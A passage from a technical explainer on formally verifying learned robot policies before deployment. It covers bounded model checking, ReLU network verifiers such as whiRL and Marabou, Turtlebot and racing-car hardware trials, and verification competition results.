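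A run of the checker can end in a pass, a counterexample, the result "unknown", a time-out, a crash or a lack of memory. The script should load the parameters only after a pass. To detect one, it should look for the explicit message that the search finished without finding a violation. If it only checked that the word "violation" was missing from the output, it would treat a crash with no output as a pass.

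A solver doesn't sample the runs evenly, so when it times out, all the bad runs may be in the part it has not reached. A time-out should therefore not count as even weak evidence of safety, however long the solver searched. With a gain of 1.1 and depth 14, for example, the cart breaks the limit from starts above about 0.864. Suppose a solver works upwards from 0 and runs out of time at 0.75. It has covered three quarters of the starts between 0 and 1 without finding a violation, yet more than half of the remaining starts are bad. Parameters that only just pass or fail are also often the slowest to check, because a solver that works with boxes has to split the boxes very finely to tell a pass from a failure.

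If the checker raises the depth one step at a time, a time-out still leaves a partial result. A checker that finishes depth 9 and runs out of time at depth 10 has proved that the model is safe for nine steps. But if the engineer chose a depth of 14 because the robot needs 14 safe steps, that proof is not enough to justify loading the parameters.

After a time-out, the engineer may rerun the same check with a longer limit or a different solver. An exhaustive search that finishes is a proof no matter how many attempts came before it, whereas repeating random tests until the result is good would be misleading, because a bad policy can pass by chance. But if the engineer reduces the depth or narrows the starting range, a pass covers less than they had decided the robot needs.

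### Loading the parameters or keeping the old ones

The gate protects the robot only if no other software can change the parameters after the check. UnCoVerCPS's *Human robot interaction* (2018) draws lessons from applying a European project's verification method to a robot that works alongside people. One lesson was that engineers could not simply add the method to existing robot software as an "end filter". Parts of the robot's own code had to reach at least safety integrity level 2, on a four-level scale of how reliably a safety function must work, and could not share computing resources with code developed to a lower standard. The same reasoning applies to the program that loads learned parameters, since a fault there could let unchecked parameters onto the robot.

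If the check rejects the new parameters, engineers can use any counterexample to repair or retrain the policy while the robot continues with its last accepted parameters. In the first round of learning, no earlier parameters have been accepted, so the robot needs hand-chosen parameters that have passed the same check, or it has to stay switched off.

### A robot that learns to defend its goal

In air hockey, two players hit a puck across a table on a cushion of air, and each tries to get it into the other's goal. Metta and Tacchella, with Lorenzo Natale, Shashank Pathak and Luca Pulina, chose the game in 2010 to study whether a robot that learns can be both safe and good at its task. Their robot played against a human and had to learn to concede as few goals as possible. It had to see, decide and move fast, and stay safe the whole time it was learning.

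The researchers define safety as a proof that the control system never reaches a potentially dangerous configuration, and effectiveness as doing the task at an acceptable level of quality. They note that the two usually compete. For example, an arm that never moves is safe but blocks shots only by chance. An arm that lunges at every puck may stop more shots, but it is also more likely to hit the edge of the table or the opponent's hand.

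The researchers described the control system with automata and applied verification tools to it. They conclude from experiments that this can make the robot safe "without heavily compromising effectiveness". That wording allows for some loss, but the abstract does not give the number of goals conceded, the depth of the checks or the time they took. *Safe Learning with Real-Time Constraints* (2010), by the same researchers, also studies the robot. Its abstract emphasises that the robot must act in real time and reports the same result, again without figures.

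Later slides and citations give some clues about what the robot learned and how the researchers checked it. In the slides, Pathak and colleagues recall that the earlier work used a real air hockey table and supervised learning, or learning from examples that include the right answer. *Safe Learning with Real-Time Constraints* cites the article on the solver iSAT, the original work on hybrid automata, and a training algorithm for support vector regression, which fits a formula to examples. *More Adaptive Does not Imply Less Safe (with Formal Verification)* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2017) surveys the group's work and cites HySAT, the bounded model checker built on iSAT.

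These clues suggest a learned regression inside a hybrid automaton, and the researchers may have checked that automaton to a fixed depth. This reading is plausible but not established, because researchers also cite tools they don't use. The study is good evidence that people have combined formal verification with learning in a fast physical game, but weaker evidence that they used bounded model checking in particular.

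In the follow-up, Pathak and colleagues moved from the real table to a simulator and from supervised to reinforcement learning. They divided the robot's possible states and actions into a finite number of cases. For each action a in a state s, the robot learned a score Q(s, a), an estimate of the future reward. It then picked actions at random, with probabilities proportional to

e^(κ·Q(s, a))

The number κ sets how strongly the robot prefers actions with high scores. If κ is 5 and two actions score 1 and 0, the robot still picks the worse one about once in 149 times. If that action is dangerous, a check that the robot never reaches an unsafe state will fail, even though the robot has learned to avoid the action.

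Pathak and colleagues set a limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. They estimated from simulated play how likely each state was to lead to each other state, then used two probabilistic model checkers, PRISM and MRMC, to calculate the overall probability of reaching an unsafe state. If a policy failed, they repaired it and checked it again. *Testing a learn-verify-repair approach for safe human-robot interaction* (Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella, 2015) later tested the same approach for robots that interact with people. A policy that passes such a check may still occasionally reach an unsafe state, whereas passing bounded model checking rules this out for every run of the model up to the chosen depth.

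Air hockey is still a demanding test for learning robots. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (2024) reports on a competition at NeurIPS 2023, a machine learning conference, where teams had to cope with safety problems, real-time limits and differences between simulation and hardware. Solutions that combined learning with prior knowledge did better than those that relied on data alone. Writing a closed-loop model also requires prior knowledge of how the arm and the puck move.

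### Proving that a learned prediction stays in range

Leofante and Tacchella (2016), in *Learning in physical domains*, check a smaller part of the system. They use an SMT solver to prove that the predictions of a support vector regression stay within bounds as long as its inputs meet stated conditions. The prediction for an input x has the form

f(x) = α1·k(x1, x) + … + αn·k(xn, x) + b

Here x1 to xn are training examples that the regression has kept, and the function k, called a kernel, measures how similar x is to each of them. Learning sets the weights α1 to αn and the constant b.

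Suppose such a regression calculates how many degrees an air hockey arm should turn, given a sensor reading x between 0 and 4:

f(x) = 30·e^(−(x−1)²) + 20·e^(−(x−3)²)

The arm hits the edge of the table if it turns more than 40 degrees, so the solver searches for a reading that satisfies 0 ≤ x ≤ 4 and f(x) > 40. The first term is at most 30 and the second at most 20, so f(x) is at most 50, which is not enough to rule out a collision. Splitting the range at 2 gives tighter bounds. For readings from 0 to 2, the second term is at most 7.4, so the total is at most 37.4. For readings from 2 to 4, the first term is at most 11.1, so the total is at most 31.1. Therefore no reading between 0 and 4 can make the arm turn more than 40 degrees, and the true maximum is about 30.4.

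Leofante and Tacchella developed their method for active learning, in which a robot saves costly hardware trials by collecting new examples only where they are likely to improve its predictions most. When a new example changes the weights, the proof for the old weights no longer applies. They showed in experiments that the approach was feasible and compared it with Gaussian processes, another regression method, which provide bounds on their predictions without a separate solver.

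A Gaussian process gives each prediction a margin of uncertainty, which indicates how far the true value might be from it. The true value will still fall outside a 95% margin about one time in 20, even if all the method's assumptions hold. The SMT proof covers every allowed input but only limits what the regression can output, so the air hockey arm could stay within its 40 degrees and still turn the wrong way for every shot.

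A proven range can also make the whole robot easier to check. In the closed-loop model, the engineer can replace the regression with a rule that the arm may turn by any angle from 0 to 40 degrees. This is an over-approximation, so if the model passes, the result holds for every regression that stays within the range. After another round of learning, the engineer only has to prove the range again, as long as the rest of the robot and its surroundings have not changed.

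## How is a neural network policy checked, and did the result hold on a real robot?

A solver can check a neural network policy exactly if each unit in the network is simple enough. The Turtlebot network's 32 units, which replace a negative total with zero, are of a very common kind called rectified linear units, or ReLUs. If z is the total, the output h always satisfies this condition:

(z ≤ 0 ∧ h = 0) ∨ (z ≥ 0 ∧ h = z)

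On the left the unit is off, and on the right it outputs z unchanged. Both sides are linear, so an SMT solver can handle "off" and "on" as two cases, much as it handled the two ways the line-following cart could break its limit.

Some networks instead use the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a smooth S-shaped curve with no straight pieces. This kind of exact check does not work for them, so engineers have to enclose the curve in an over-approximation or retrain the network with ReLUs.

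### A network with two units

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall. Its policy takes the distance d to the wall, in metres, and returns how far to advance in the next step. The network has two ReLUs:

- h1 = max(0, d − 1)
- h2 = max(0, d − 3)
- advance = 2·h1 − 2·h2

Two units have four combinations of off and on. The solver can discard one of them at once, because h2 is on only above 3 metres, where h1 is on too. The other three give the robot's whole behaviour:

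| Distance d | h1 | h2 | Advance | Next distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | Off | Off | 0 | d |
| 1 to 3 | On | Off | 2d − 2 | 2 − d |
| 3 or more | On | On | 4 | d − 4 |

The policy looks cautious, since the robot stops whenever it is within a metre of the wall. Suppose the robot starts at a distance d between 5 and 6.5 metres from the wall and must never touch it. At depth 1 both units are on, so the next distance is d − 4, which is between 1 and 2.5 metres, and the policy passes at this depth.

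Checking to depth 2 needs a second copy of the network, with the same weights but its own variables. The model of the surroundings connects the two copies by setting the second copy's input distance to the first distance minus the first advance. In the second copy, h1 is on and h2 is off, so the distance after two steps is 2 − (d − 4), or 6 − d. That is zero or less for every start from 6 metres upwards. A robot that starts at 6.5 metres is at 2.5 metres after one step and −0.5 metres after two, which means it has hit the wall.

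The two copies have four units between them, which gives 16 combinations, but only one is possible from these starting distances. Solvers avoid most of their work by ruling out impossible combinations. They calculate the range of each unit's total, fix every unit whose total cannot change sign, and split the remaining units into cases.

Using only the range of each value can cause false alarms. Over the starting distances, h1 lies between 4 and 5.5 and h2 between 2 and 3.5. A program that treated the two as unrelated would calculate that the robot might advance by anything from 1 to 7 metres, although it always advances by exactly 4. The program would then falsely report a possible collision at depth 1. An exact solver avoids this error because its formula includes the relationship between h1 and h2.

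Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, describe two ways to calculate bounds over many steps. A program can bound one step at a time, feeding each result into the next, or bound all the steps chained together in one calculation. The step-by-step method is faster but gives looser bounds. They used this method and rewarded policies during training for having tight bounds. In simulation, two policies for a wheeled robot behaved almost identically, but the step-by-step method gave much tighter bounds for the one trained with the larger reward for tightness. How easily a policy passes can therefore depend on how it was trained as well as on how it behaves.

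### whiRL: network copies inside a bounded model checker

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) presents whiRL, a tool that joins the copies automatically. The user supplies the network, the range of each input, the starting states, the transition condition, the good or bad states and the depth k. whiRL joins k copies of the network into one large network and adds conditions that tie each copy's inputs to the previous step. It then passes the problem to Marabou, a solver for neural networks that combines a standard method for linear conditions with range calculations and case splits.

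whiRL's test cases were computer systems, not robots. Aurora sets how fast a computer sends data over the Internet, Pensieve chooses the picture quality of a streamed video, and DeepRM assigns jobs to machines in a data centre. Eliyahu and colleagues chose such systems partly because their networks are small and take a few meaningful numbers as input instead of raw images.

Aurora's network, for example, has 48 units and takes 30 numbers as input, three statistics on delay and lost data for each of the last ten steps. The transition condition is easy to write because each step shifts this history by one place, dropping the oldest entries and adding new ones. The new entries can take any value that the property allows, so the model does not have to predict how the Internet will behave.

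The table gives the results that Eliyahu and colleagues report for Aurora and Pensieve.

| System | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, do not keep the same rate forever | No violation found up to k = 10 |
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, eventually send faster | Violated at k = 2 |
| Aurora | After heavy data loss, slow down at once | Violated at k = 1 |
| Aurora | Under lasting heavy loss, eventually slow down | No violation up to k = 8; time-outs at 9 and 10 |
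| Pensieve | On a fast connection, do not stay at the lowest quality | Violated at every k from 2 to 8 |
| Pensieve | On a slow connection, do not keep choosing higher quality | No violation for k from 2 to 8 |

In the counterexample at k = 2, Aurora kept lowering its rate on a perfect connection until it reached the minimum, then stayed there. DeepRM violated three of its four requirements in a single step.

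Aurora's three "forever" and "eventually" requirements are liveness properties, so whiRL searched for a loop that the system could repeat forever. A pass up to k = 10 rules out only short loops. Pensieve cannot loop, because one of its inputs is the number of video pieces left, which keeps falling. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore checked whether it could behave badly throughout a short video, which lasts 36 seconds at k = 8.

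The results do not apply directly to the original systems. Aurora's network used tanh units, which Marabou did not support, so Eliyahu and colleagues retrained it with ReLUs and obtained similar rewards. They also removed the random choices from Pensieve and DeepRM.

### What the Turtlebot policies had to avoid

Amir and colleagues applied the same approach, again with Marabou, to the Turtlebot. Their 780 policies came from three reinforcement learning algorithms, with 260 from each:

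- DDQN learns a score for every action in every situation, and the robot takes the action with the highest score.
- Reinforce adjusts the policy directly, to make actions that led to high rewards more likely.
- PPO also adjusts the policy directly, but it trains a second network to judge the results and limits how much the policy changes in one update.

For each algorithm, the researchers trained from 52 random seeds and kept five policies from each, saved after different amounts of training. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes the same study, adds that none of the selected policies collided in ordinary evaluation.

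Three of the six properties concern collisions, one each for an obstacle straight ahead, 30 degrees to the left and 30 degrees to the right. Each needs only one call of the network. The sensor facing the obstacle reads between 13.5 and 18.5 centimetres, measured from the centre of the robot, and the other six sensors read at least 20 centimetres. The solver searches for readings in these ranges that make "forward" the network's highest output. A robot that moves forward on such readings hits the obstacle within two 5-centimetre steps, although it could have turned away.

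A pass on one call would hold at any moment of a run when the readings are within the stated ranges, because the search includes every reading in those ranges, however the robot came to have it. But the ranges leave out some ordinary situations. In the corner of a room, for instance, the front sensor and the one beside it may both read 15 centimetres while the way to the right is open. None of the three collision checks covers that case, because each allows only one short reading.

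The other three properties concern endless turning. In an alternating loop, the robot turns right, then left, and is back where it began. Since the policy always gives the same action for the same readings, the robot repeats these two turns forever. The alternating loop takes two calls of the network. A full cycle to the left or right takes 12, because the robot needs 12 turns of 30 degrees to face the same way again.

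For these longer checks, the model must predict what the sensors will read after each turn. Amir and colleagues made this easy by setting the sensors 30 degrees apart, the same angle as one turn. After a right turn, six of the seven readings are the old ones shifted by one place, and only one is new. The distance to the target stays the same, and its angle changes by 30 degrees.

This shortcut doesn't work for driving forward, because the robot has no map to calculate the next readings from, so the longer checks cover only turning on the spot. The study joins up to 12 network calls in a closed loop, but it does not check a whole drive to the target.

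### How many policies failed

The table shows how many of each algorithm's 260 policies violated each property in Amir and colleagues' results, with the number left undecided in brackets.

| Property | Network calls | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, obstacle ahead | 1 | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision, obstacle to the left | 1 | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision, obstacle to the right | 1 | 258 | 252 | 207 |
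| Alternating loop | 2 | 260 | 145 | 214 (1) |
| Full cycle to the left | 12 | 56 (127) | 5 (70) | 26 (36) |
| Full cycle to the right | 12 | 56 (143) | 120 (43) | 30 (32) |

All 260 DDQN policies violated at least one collision property, as did 256 of the Reinforce policies and 236 of the PPO policies. The other 28 policies passed all three collision properties, and 24 of them were trained with PPO. Only two of the 780 policies passed all six properties, both trained with PPO.

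Collision checks usually took seconds, alternating-loop checks minutes and full-cycle checks hours. Of the 4,680 checks, 450 reached the 12-hour limit and two failed because of errors in Marabou. All the time-outs were among the 1,560 full-cycle checks, which were run at depth 12, so 29% of those checks gave no answer. For DDQN, just over half of the full-cycle checks gave no answer.

Amir and colleagues also used the five policies from each seed to test whether further training could undo a good property. They counted the cases in which a policy passed a full-cycle check and a later policy from the same seed failed it, and found 21 for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and one for PPO. They consider PPO's low count unsurprising, since PPO limits how much each update changes the policy. Such losses are one reason to check retrained parameters again, even when the success rate has stayed high.

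A policy could pass the collision checks by hardly ever moving forward, so the researchers also measured caution. They had the solver find the shortest distance to an obstacle ahead at which the policy could still choose to move forward. Each query involves one network call, and halving the search range after each result narrows the distance to within a centimetre. Of the two policies that passed everything, one could move forward with an obstacle slightly over 42 centimetres away. The other never moved forward with an obstacle closer than 88 centimetres, so it might fail to reach a target near a wall.

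In a related experiment, Corsi trained policies with three added rules: do not turn back and forth, do not turn more than 180 degrees one way, and do not turn when the way to the target is clear. Marabou then checked 60 policies trained with the rules and 60 trained without them against each rule, making 180 checks per group. Of the checks on policies trained with the rules, 113 passed, 31 found a violation and 36 gave no answer. None of the checks on the other policies passed. The policies trained with the rules also reached the target in about 95% of runs, compared with 87% for the others. The rules concern wasted movement, not collisions, but the result suggests that a designer can train a policy to have a property and then prove that it does, at least in a network this small.

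### A pass with a margin

A Turtlebot policy could pass the check and still choose to move forward into an obstacle, because Amir and colleagues counted a forward move as a collision only if the output for "forward" beat the other two by a set margin. The margin was 0.042 for DDQN, 1.904 for Reinforce and 4.821 for PPO. They used margins to compare the algorithms fairly, because the algorithms produce outputs on different scales.

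The robot takes the action with the highest output, even if its lead is smaller than the margin the check requires. Suppose the robot faces an obstacle and its PPO policy outputs 10 for "forward", 6 for "left" and 5 for "right". The robot drives into the obstacle, but the check does not count this as a violation because the lead is only 4.

Leads this small are common, since the researchers recorded about 4,000 decisions for each algorithm and set the margin so that the lead fell below it in three quarters of them. The 752 rejections still stand, and a stricter check might have produced more. But the 28 accepted policies may still drive the robot into an obstacle on some readings, even in the situations that the check covers.

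A gate should set this margin to zero, or reverse it so that the gate also rejects policies that come close to choosing "forward". The reversed margin would allow for small differences between the solver's arithmetic and the robot's.

### Could a quicker search have found the same faults?

An engineer can use a gradient attack instead of a solver to look for readings that lead the network to choose a wrong action. The attack starts from one set of readings, calculates which small changes would most raise the output for the wrong action, makes those changes and repeats. This is a form of falsification, which looks for violations. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish it from verification because failing to find a violation does not guarantee that none exists.

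Amir and colleagues ran such an attack on all 780 policies for the three collision properties, with 40 rounds of changes and the same margins as before. The attack can find a violation, but it can't prove that none exists.

| Algorithm | Violations found by the attack | Violations found by Marabou | Share found by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 405 | 765 | 53% |
| Reinforce | 671 | 761 | 88% |
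| PPO | 345 | 600 | 58% |
| Total | 1,421 | 2,126 | 67% |

The attack missed 705 violations. It did worst on DDQN and PPO, so an engineer who relied on it would also have misjudged the algorithms' relative safety. By the attack's count, Reinforce looks worse than DDQN, but the exact check found them almost equal. The comparison somewhat understates what the attack can find, since each search started only from the middle of the allowed ranges. Searching from more starting points would probably have found more violations, but it could not have proved that there were none.

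The collision checks took only seconds, so there was little reason to settle for the attack. An attack could still reject bad policies quickly if the network were too large for the solver.

### The policies on the physical Turtlebot

Amir and colleagues then ran policies on a physical Turtlebot. They report that policies that had failed the check misbehaved on the robot, and they published a video with examples. They don't give the number of trials or a collision rate for the accepted policies.

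A rejection is much easier to confirm than a pass, because a counterexample lists the seven distances and the direction and distance of the target. An experimenter can place obstacles to match, start the robot and watch its next move. One collision shows that the fault exists outside the model, and that the sensors, units of measurement and robot's dimensions match the model well enough in that situation.

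When a policy passes the check, there is no particular situation to test on the robot, so the experimenter can only run the robot many times and count collisions. After ten runs without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The Turtlebot policies are harder still to test this way, because even the faulty ones rarely failed in ordinary use.

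The Turtlebot study is good evidence that the solver finds real faults, but it does not measure how much safer an accepted policy is than a rejected one. A further trial could measure this by running accepted and rejected policies many times each on the same obstacle courses and comparing their collisions.

### A racing car with and without a proof

An earlier experiment did compare the two groups on hardware. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, trained neural networks to steer a small racing car, the F1/10, around a right-angled bend in a hallway. The car drove at up to about 2.4 metres per second. Its network used 21 distances from a laser scanner to set the steering ten times a second.

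The researchers checked a seven-second run, or 70 control steps. The car could start anywhere in a 20-centimetre range and had to stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls. Because their networks used tanh units, the researchers did not use the on-or-off encoding. Instead, a tool called Verisig turned each network into a hybrid automaton, and Flow\* calculated an over-approximation of the states the car could reach. The tools proved 7 of the 12 controllers safe. They did not finish on four others and crashed on the last, so they produced no counterexample for these five.

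All 12 controllers then drove the real car, ten times in each of two settings. In one setting, the researchers had covered most of the reflective surfaces in the hallway. In the other, they left the hallway as it was. These are the runs in which the car did not hit a wall:

| Controllers | Reflective surfaces covered | Hallway as it was |
|---|---|---|
| 7 with a proof | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
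| 5 without a proof | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

In the covered hallway, controllers with a proof usually drove safely, but so did those without one. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that the proof was strongly correlated with safe driving there, which is a stronger claim than the counts support. The model was fairly accurate, but the check did not identify better controllers.

In the unmodified hallway, the results favour the proof even less once the training algorithm is taken into account. Five of the proved controllers were trained with TD3, and each was safe in nine runs out of ten, as was the one TD3 controller without a proof. The other two proved controllers were trained with DDPG and were safe in two of their 20 runs, while the four DDPG controllers without a proof were safe in 20 of 40.

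The crashes came from laser reflections, which the model left out. When a ray bounced off a shiny surface, the scanner registered open space where there was a wall. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), which revisits these trials, also attributes the crashes to reflected rays.

The two DDPG controllers had also been harder to verify. The tools split the range of starting positions into small pieces and used smaller ones when a proof failed. Pieces of 0.5 centimetres were enough for the five TD3 controllers, but the DDPG controllers needed pieces of 0.2 centimetres. Ivanov and colleagues note that a controller that needs smaller pieces may be more sensitive to input errors. Two controllers are too few to establish a rule, but an engineer could reasonably record how hard each proof was as well as whether it succeeded.

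### Trials since 2025

More recent projects have also followed a check with a test on a physical robot, though their checks do not search every run. *ROVER* (2025) treats the policy as a black box, using only the robot's behavior and not the network's weights. The researchers drove a Turtlebot 3 with the original policy and with one they had trained further after the check. They scaled the course down to a quarter of its simulated size and halved the robot's speed. Both policies reached the goal, and the later one took a smoother path, although the real robot turned more often than the simulated one. Since the original policy also arrived safely, the test is evidence of better driving but not of fewer collisions.

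In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) ran policies on a real cart-pole and quadrotor only after the policies passed a check, but that check was statistical and used a sample of simulated runs.

One reason to accept a weaker check is that it requires less of the policy and the model. Curcio and colleagues explain in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* that formal methods can give rigorous guarantees, but whether they can be used often depends on the design of the network, the model of the system and the complexity of the states and disturbances to cover. Verifying the racing car had already run into such limits, because its scanner could measure 1,081 distances and Verisig could handle only about 40.

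## How long does the check take?

A gate costs time in four places. An engineer builds the closed-loop model, usually once per robot, and writes the safety property, once per rule. A solver then searches the model for a violation, and it has to search again after every update to the parameters. If the model takes M hours, the property P hours and each search S hours, then N updates cost

M + P + N × S

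M and P are hours of skilled work by an engineer, and N × S is computer time. Suppose the model needs 160 hours, the property needs 16, and the robot learns for 1,000 rounds. If each search lasts half an hour, the solver runs for 500 hours. If each lasts two seconds, it runs for 33 minutes, and nearly all the total time is the engineer's. Search times vary this much in practice, even between two networks of the same size that do the same job.

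### What makes a search slow

A ReLU is either off or on, so the Turtlebot network's 32 ReLUs have 2^32 on/off patterns, about 4.3 billion, for a single call. A program that tried a million patterns a second would finish in 72 minutes. A check of k calls contains k copies of the network and has 2^(32k) patterns, so each extra call multiplies the count by about 4.3 billion. The Turtlebot's full-cycle checks had 12 calls, and the same program would need about 585,000 years for just two.

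Solvers can finish such checks only because most patterns never occur. The number that can occur depends on how many inputs vary. With one input, each unit in the first layer switches at a single point on a line. Sixteen points cut a line into at most 17 pieces, so a first layer of 16 units has at most 17 patterns out of 65,536 conceivable ones. With two inputs, each unit switches along a straight line, and 16 lines cut a plane into at most 137 pieces. With the Turtlebot's nine inputs, the limit is 50,643, or about 77% of the conceivable patterns.

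Continuous variables in the rest of the model similarly lengthen the check. Suppose a solver has to cut each variable's range into ten parts before its bounds are tight enough. A cart with a position and a speed then needs 100 boxes, while a quadcopter with 12 state variables needs a trillion. Nonlinear terms require even finer cuts, because the solver encloses a sine, or a product of two unknowns, between simpler curves that fit closely only over a short range.

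### Settling units without branching

Before splitting the problem into cases, a verifier fixes the units whose totals cannot change sign. If it can fix 26 of the 32 units, six remain and the number of patterns falls from 4.3 billion to 64. It can fix fewer units when the input ranges are wider, because more totals can then be either positive or negative.

The verifier need not split an open unit at once. If the unit's total z can be anything from −1 to 3, its output is at least 0, at least z and at most 0.75(z + 1). These straight-line bounds keep the link between z and the output, which a plain range would lose. The verifier carries them through the network to the final outputs, which is called bound propagation. If the resulting bounds rule out a violation, the verifier never has to decide whether the unit is off or on. Otherwise, it splits one unit into its two cases, recalculates the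 bounds for each and repeats, which is called branch and bound.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results that suggest how much bounds can prove without branching. The main track had 3,373 queries. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds with branching and proved 1,982 properties. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that never branches, proved 544. That figure understates what bounds can prove, because the designers of some test sets had left out the queries that simple bounds settle. On a set of malware detectors, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and the winner 121.

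The checking time also depends on how the network is arranged. Relusplitter, a program in the competition, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same outputs but is harder to check, because it has more units that ranges cannot settle.

### The worst case

Even with better bounds, every known method for checking a ReLU network takes exponential time on some cases. Deciding whether such a network has an input that violates a property is NP-complete. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as one of the field's basic obstacles. A proposed violation is quick to confirm by running the network on that input, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to confirm.

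The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a SAT problem. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each yes/no variable and one unit for each condition. For the condition "a or b or not c", the unit outputs max(0, c − a − b). When every input is 0 or 1, this unit outputs 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so for such inputs it reaches 1 only if every condition holds.

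The inputs could also take values in between, and a second output guards against that. For each variable x, two more units calculate

x − max(0, 2x − 1)

which is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1. The second output adds these up. An input with a first output of at least 1 and a second output of 0 exists exactly when the SAT formula is satisfiable, so a network verifier that was always fast could solve every SAT problem fast.

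VNN-COMP used 100 networks built on this principle, with between 2 and 100 variables, and four tools solved them all. NP-completeness describes how solving time grows in the hardest cases, so an engineer has to run the check to find out how long it takes for a particular controller.

### What verifiers could solve in 2026

The competition allows at most six hours for a whole set of queries, with a few exceptions, and each query has its own limit. The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on five of the sets.

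| Networks | Learned parameters | Average time limit | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadcopter controller | 275 | About 30 seconds | 80 of 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
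| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved every query on the largest network, VGGNet-16, but failed on 77 of 200 queries about transformers with nearly 2,000 times fewer parameters. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but a wrong proof would be hard to notice because the designers had removed queries with known counterexamples. Each VGGNet-16 query concerns small changes to one photograph, so most of the network's units stay either active or inactive throughout. The quadcopter network has only 275 parameters, but its queries cover whole regions of the drone's possible states. Only two tools solved all 80 of them, and the third-best solved nine. A gate also has to check whole regions of states, because a robot can meet any state in its model.

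Progress has been fast on networks of moderate size. The ACAS Xu queries originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within the time limit of just under two minutes. The field has also grown. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted eight teams and 25 sets of queries in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and a year later there were 11 teams and 30 sets.

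Most of these queries don't involve a robot moving through its surroundings. A related competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category of 12 tasks for neural network controllers in a closed loop. The next table gives results Sasaki and colleagues report for CORA, a tool that computes an over-approximation of the reachable set.

| Task | State variables | Units in the network | Decisions covered | Result | Time (s) |
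|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | Proved | 3.2 |
| Quadcopter reaches its altitude | 12 | 192 | 50 | Proved | 33.4 |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 128 | 30 | Proved | 411.6 |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 128 | 30 | Proved | 2.3 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | Unknown | 95.0 |

Across its 23 checks, CORA proved 14 properties, refuted seven and left two undecided. The quadcopter has three times as many state variables as the spacecraft and its motion is much less linear, yet CORA failed only on the spacecraft. The spacecraft looked stable in simulation, but the set of possible states that CORA calculated kept growing until it was useless. The most likely causes are the spacecraft's larger network and wide range of starting positions.

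Checking the standard obstacle-avoiding robot took 181 times as long as checking the robust version, though both have the same task and network layout. The robust version learned from whole sets of states instead of single ones, so its outputs vary less across a set. For the standard version, CORA had to keep splitting the starting set into smaller pieces. A designer who expects to re-check a controller hundreds of times has a strong reason to train it on sets.

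Some proofs also cover less than the task required. CORA took 227 seconds to verify a cart that balances a pole, and succeeded only after its users had shrunk each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width. That leaves 0.4^4, or about 2.6%, of the original starting set.

The 2025 competition is hard to use as a measure of progress because its 12 tasks have not changed. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, ran five tools on these tasks and found that two had become slightly faster on some of them. The results do not show whether the tools can now handle larger controllers.

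### The gap to large robot policies

OpenVLA (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) is a policy that turns camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. It has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGGNet-16 and roughly 750,000 times as many as the quadcopter controller that CORA verified. The check that VGGNet-16 passed covered only one call, on images close to one photograph, while a gate would need to cover many calls in a row, over every scene the robot might face.

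Camera images add another difficulty because the closed-loop model has to predict the next image after each movement. One set of queries in VNN-COMP addresses this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. Its designers joined the controller to a second network that generates the camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier then handles four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and several tools solved all 60 queries. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so they don't apply to an image with, for example, a shadow that it can't generate.

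*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists the size of the networks as a current challenge, along with the difficulty of making simplified models of the surroundings that are correct and still useful. Manganaris and colleagues see an underlying conflict, because the growing complexity that makes new robots capable also limits confidence in their policies. For now, an exhaustive check over many steps is practical for controllers with perhaps a few hundred units that take a few numbers as input. If a robot's policy is much larger, the check can still cover a smaller part, such as the learned gains of the controller that carries out the policy's commands.

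### Making the next check cheaper

Some updates need no new check because they cannot break the property being checked. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2000) proved this for certain kinds of change and certain classes of property, in agents whose plans are finite-state automata (diagrams of states and permitted moves) and which adapt through the small changes used in evolutionary algorithms. For the remaining kinds of change, Gordon developed algorithms that re-verify the plan incrementally instead of from scratch.

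If learning only removes a move from the diagram, a safety property still holds, because every remaining run was already there when the plan passed the check. A liveness property might no longer hold, because the removed move may have been the only way to the goal.

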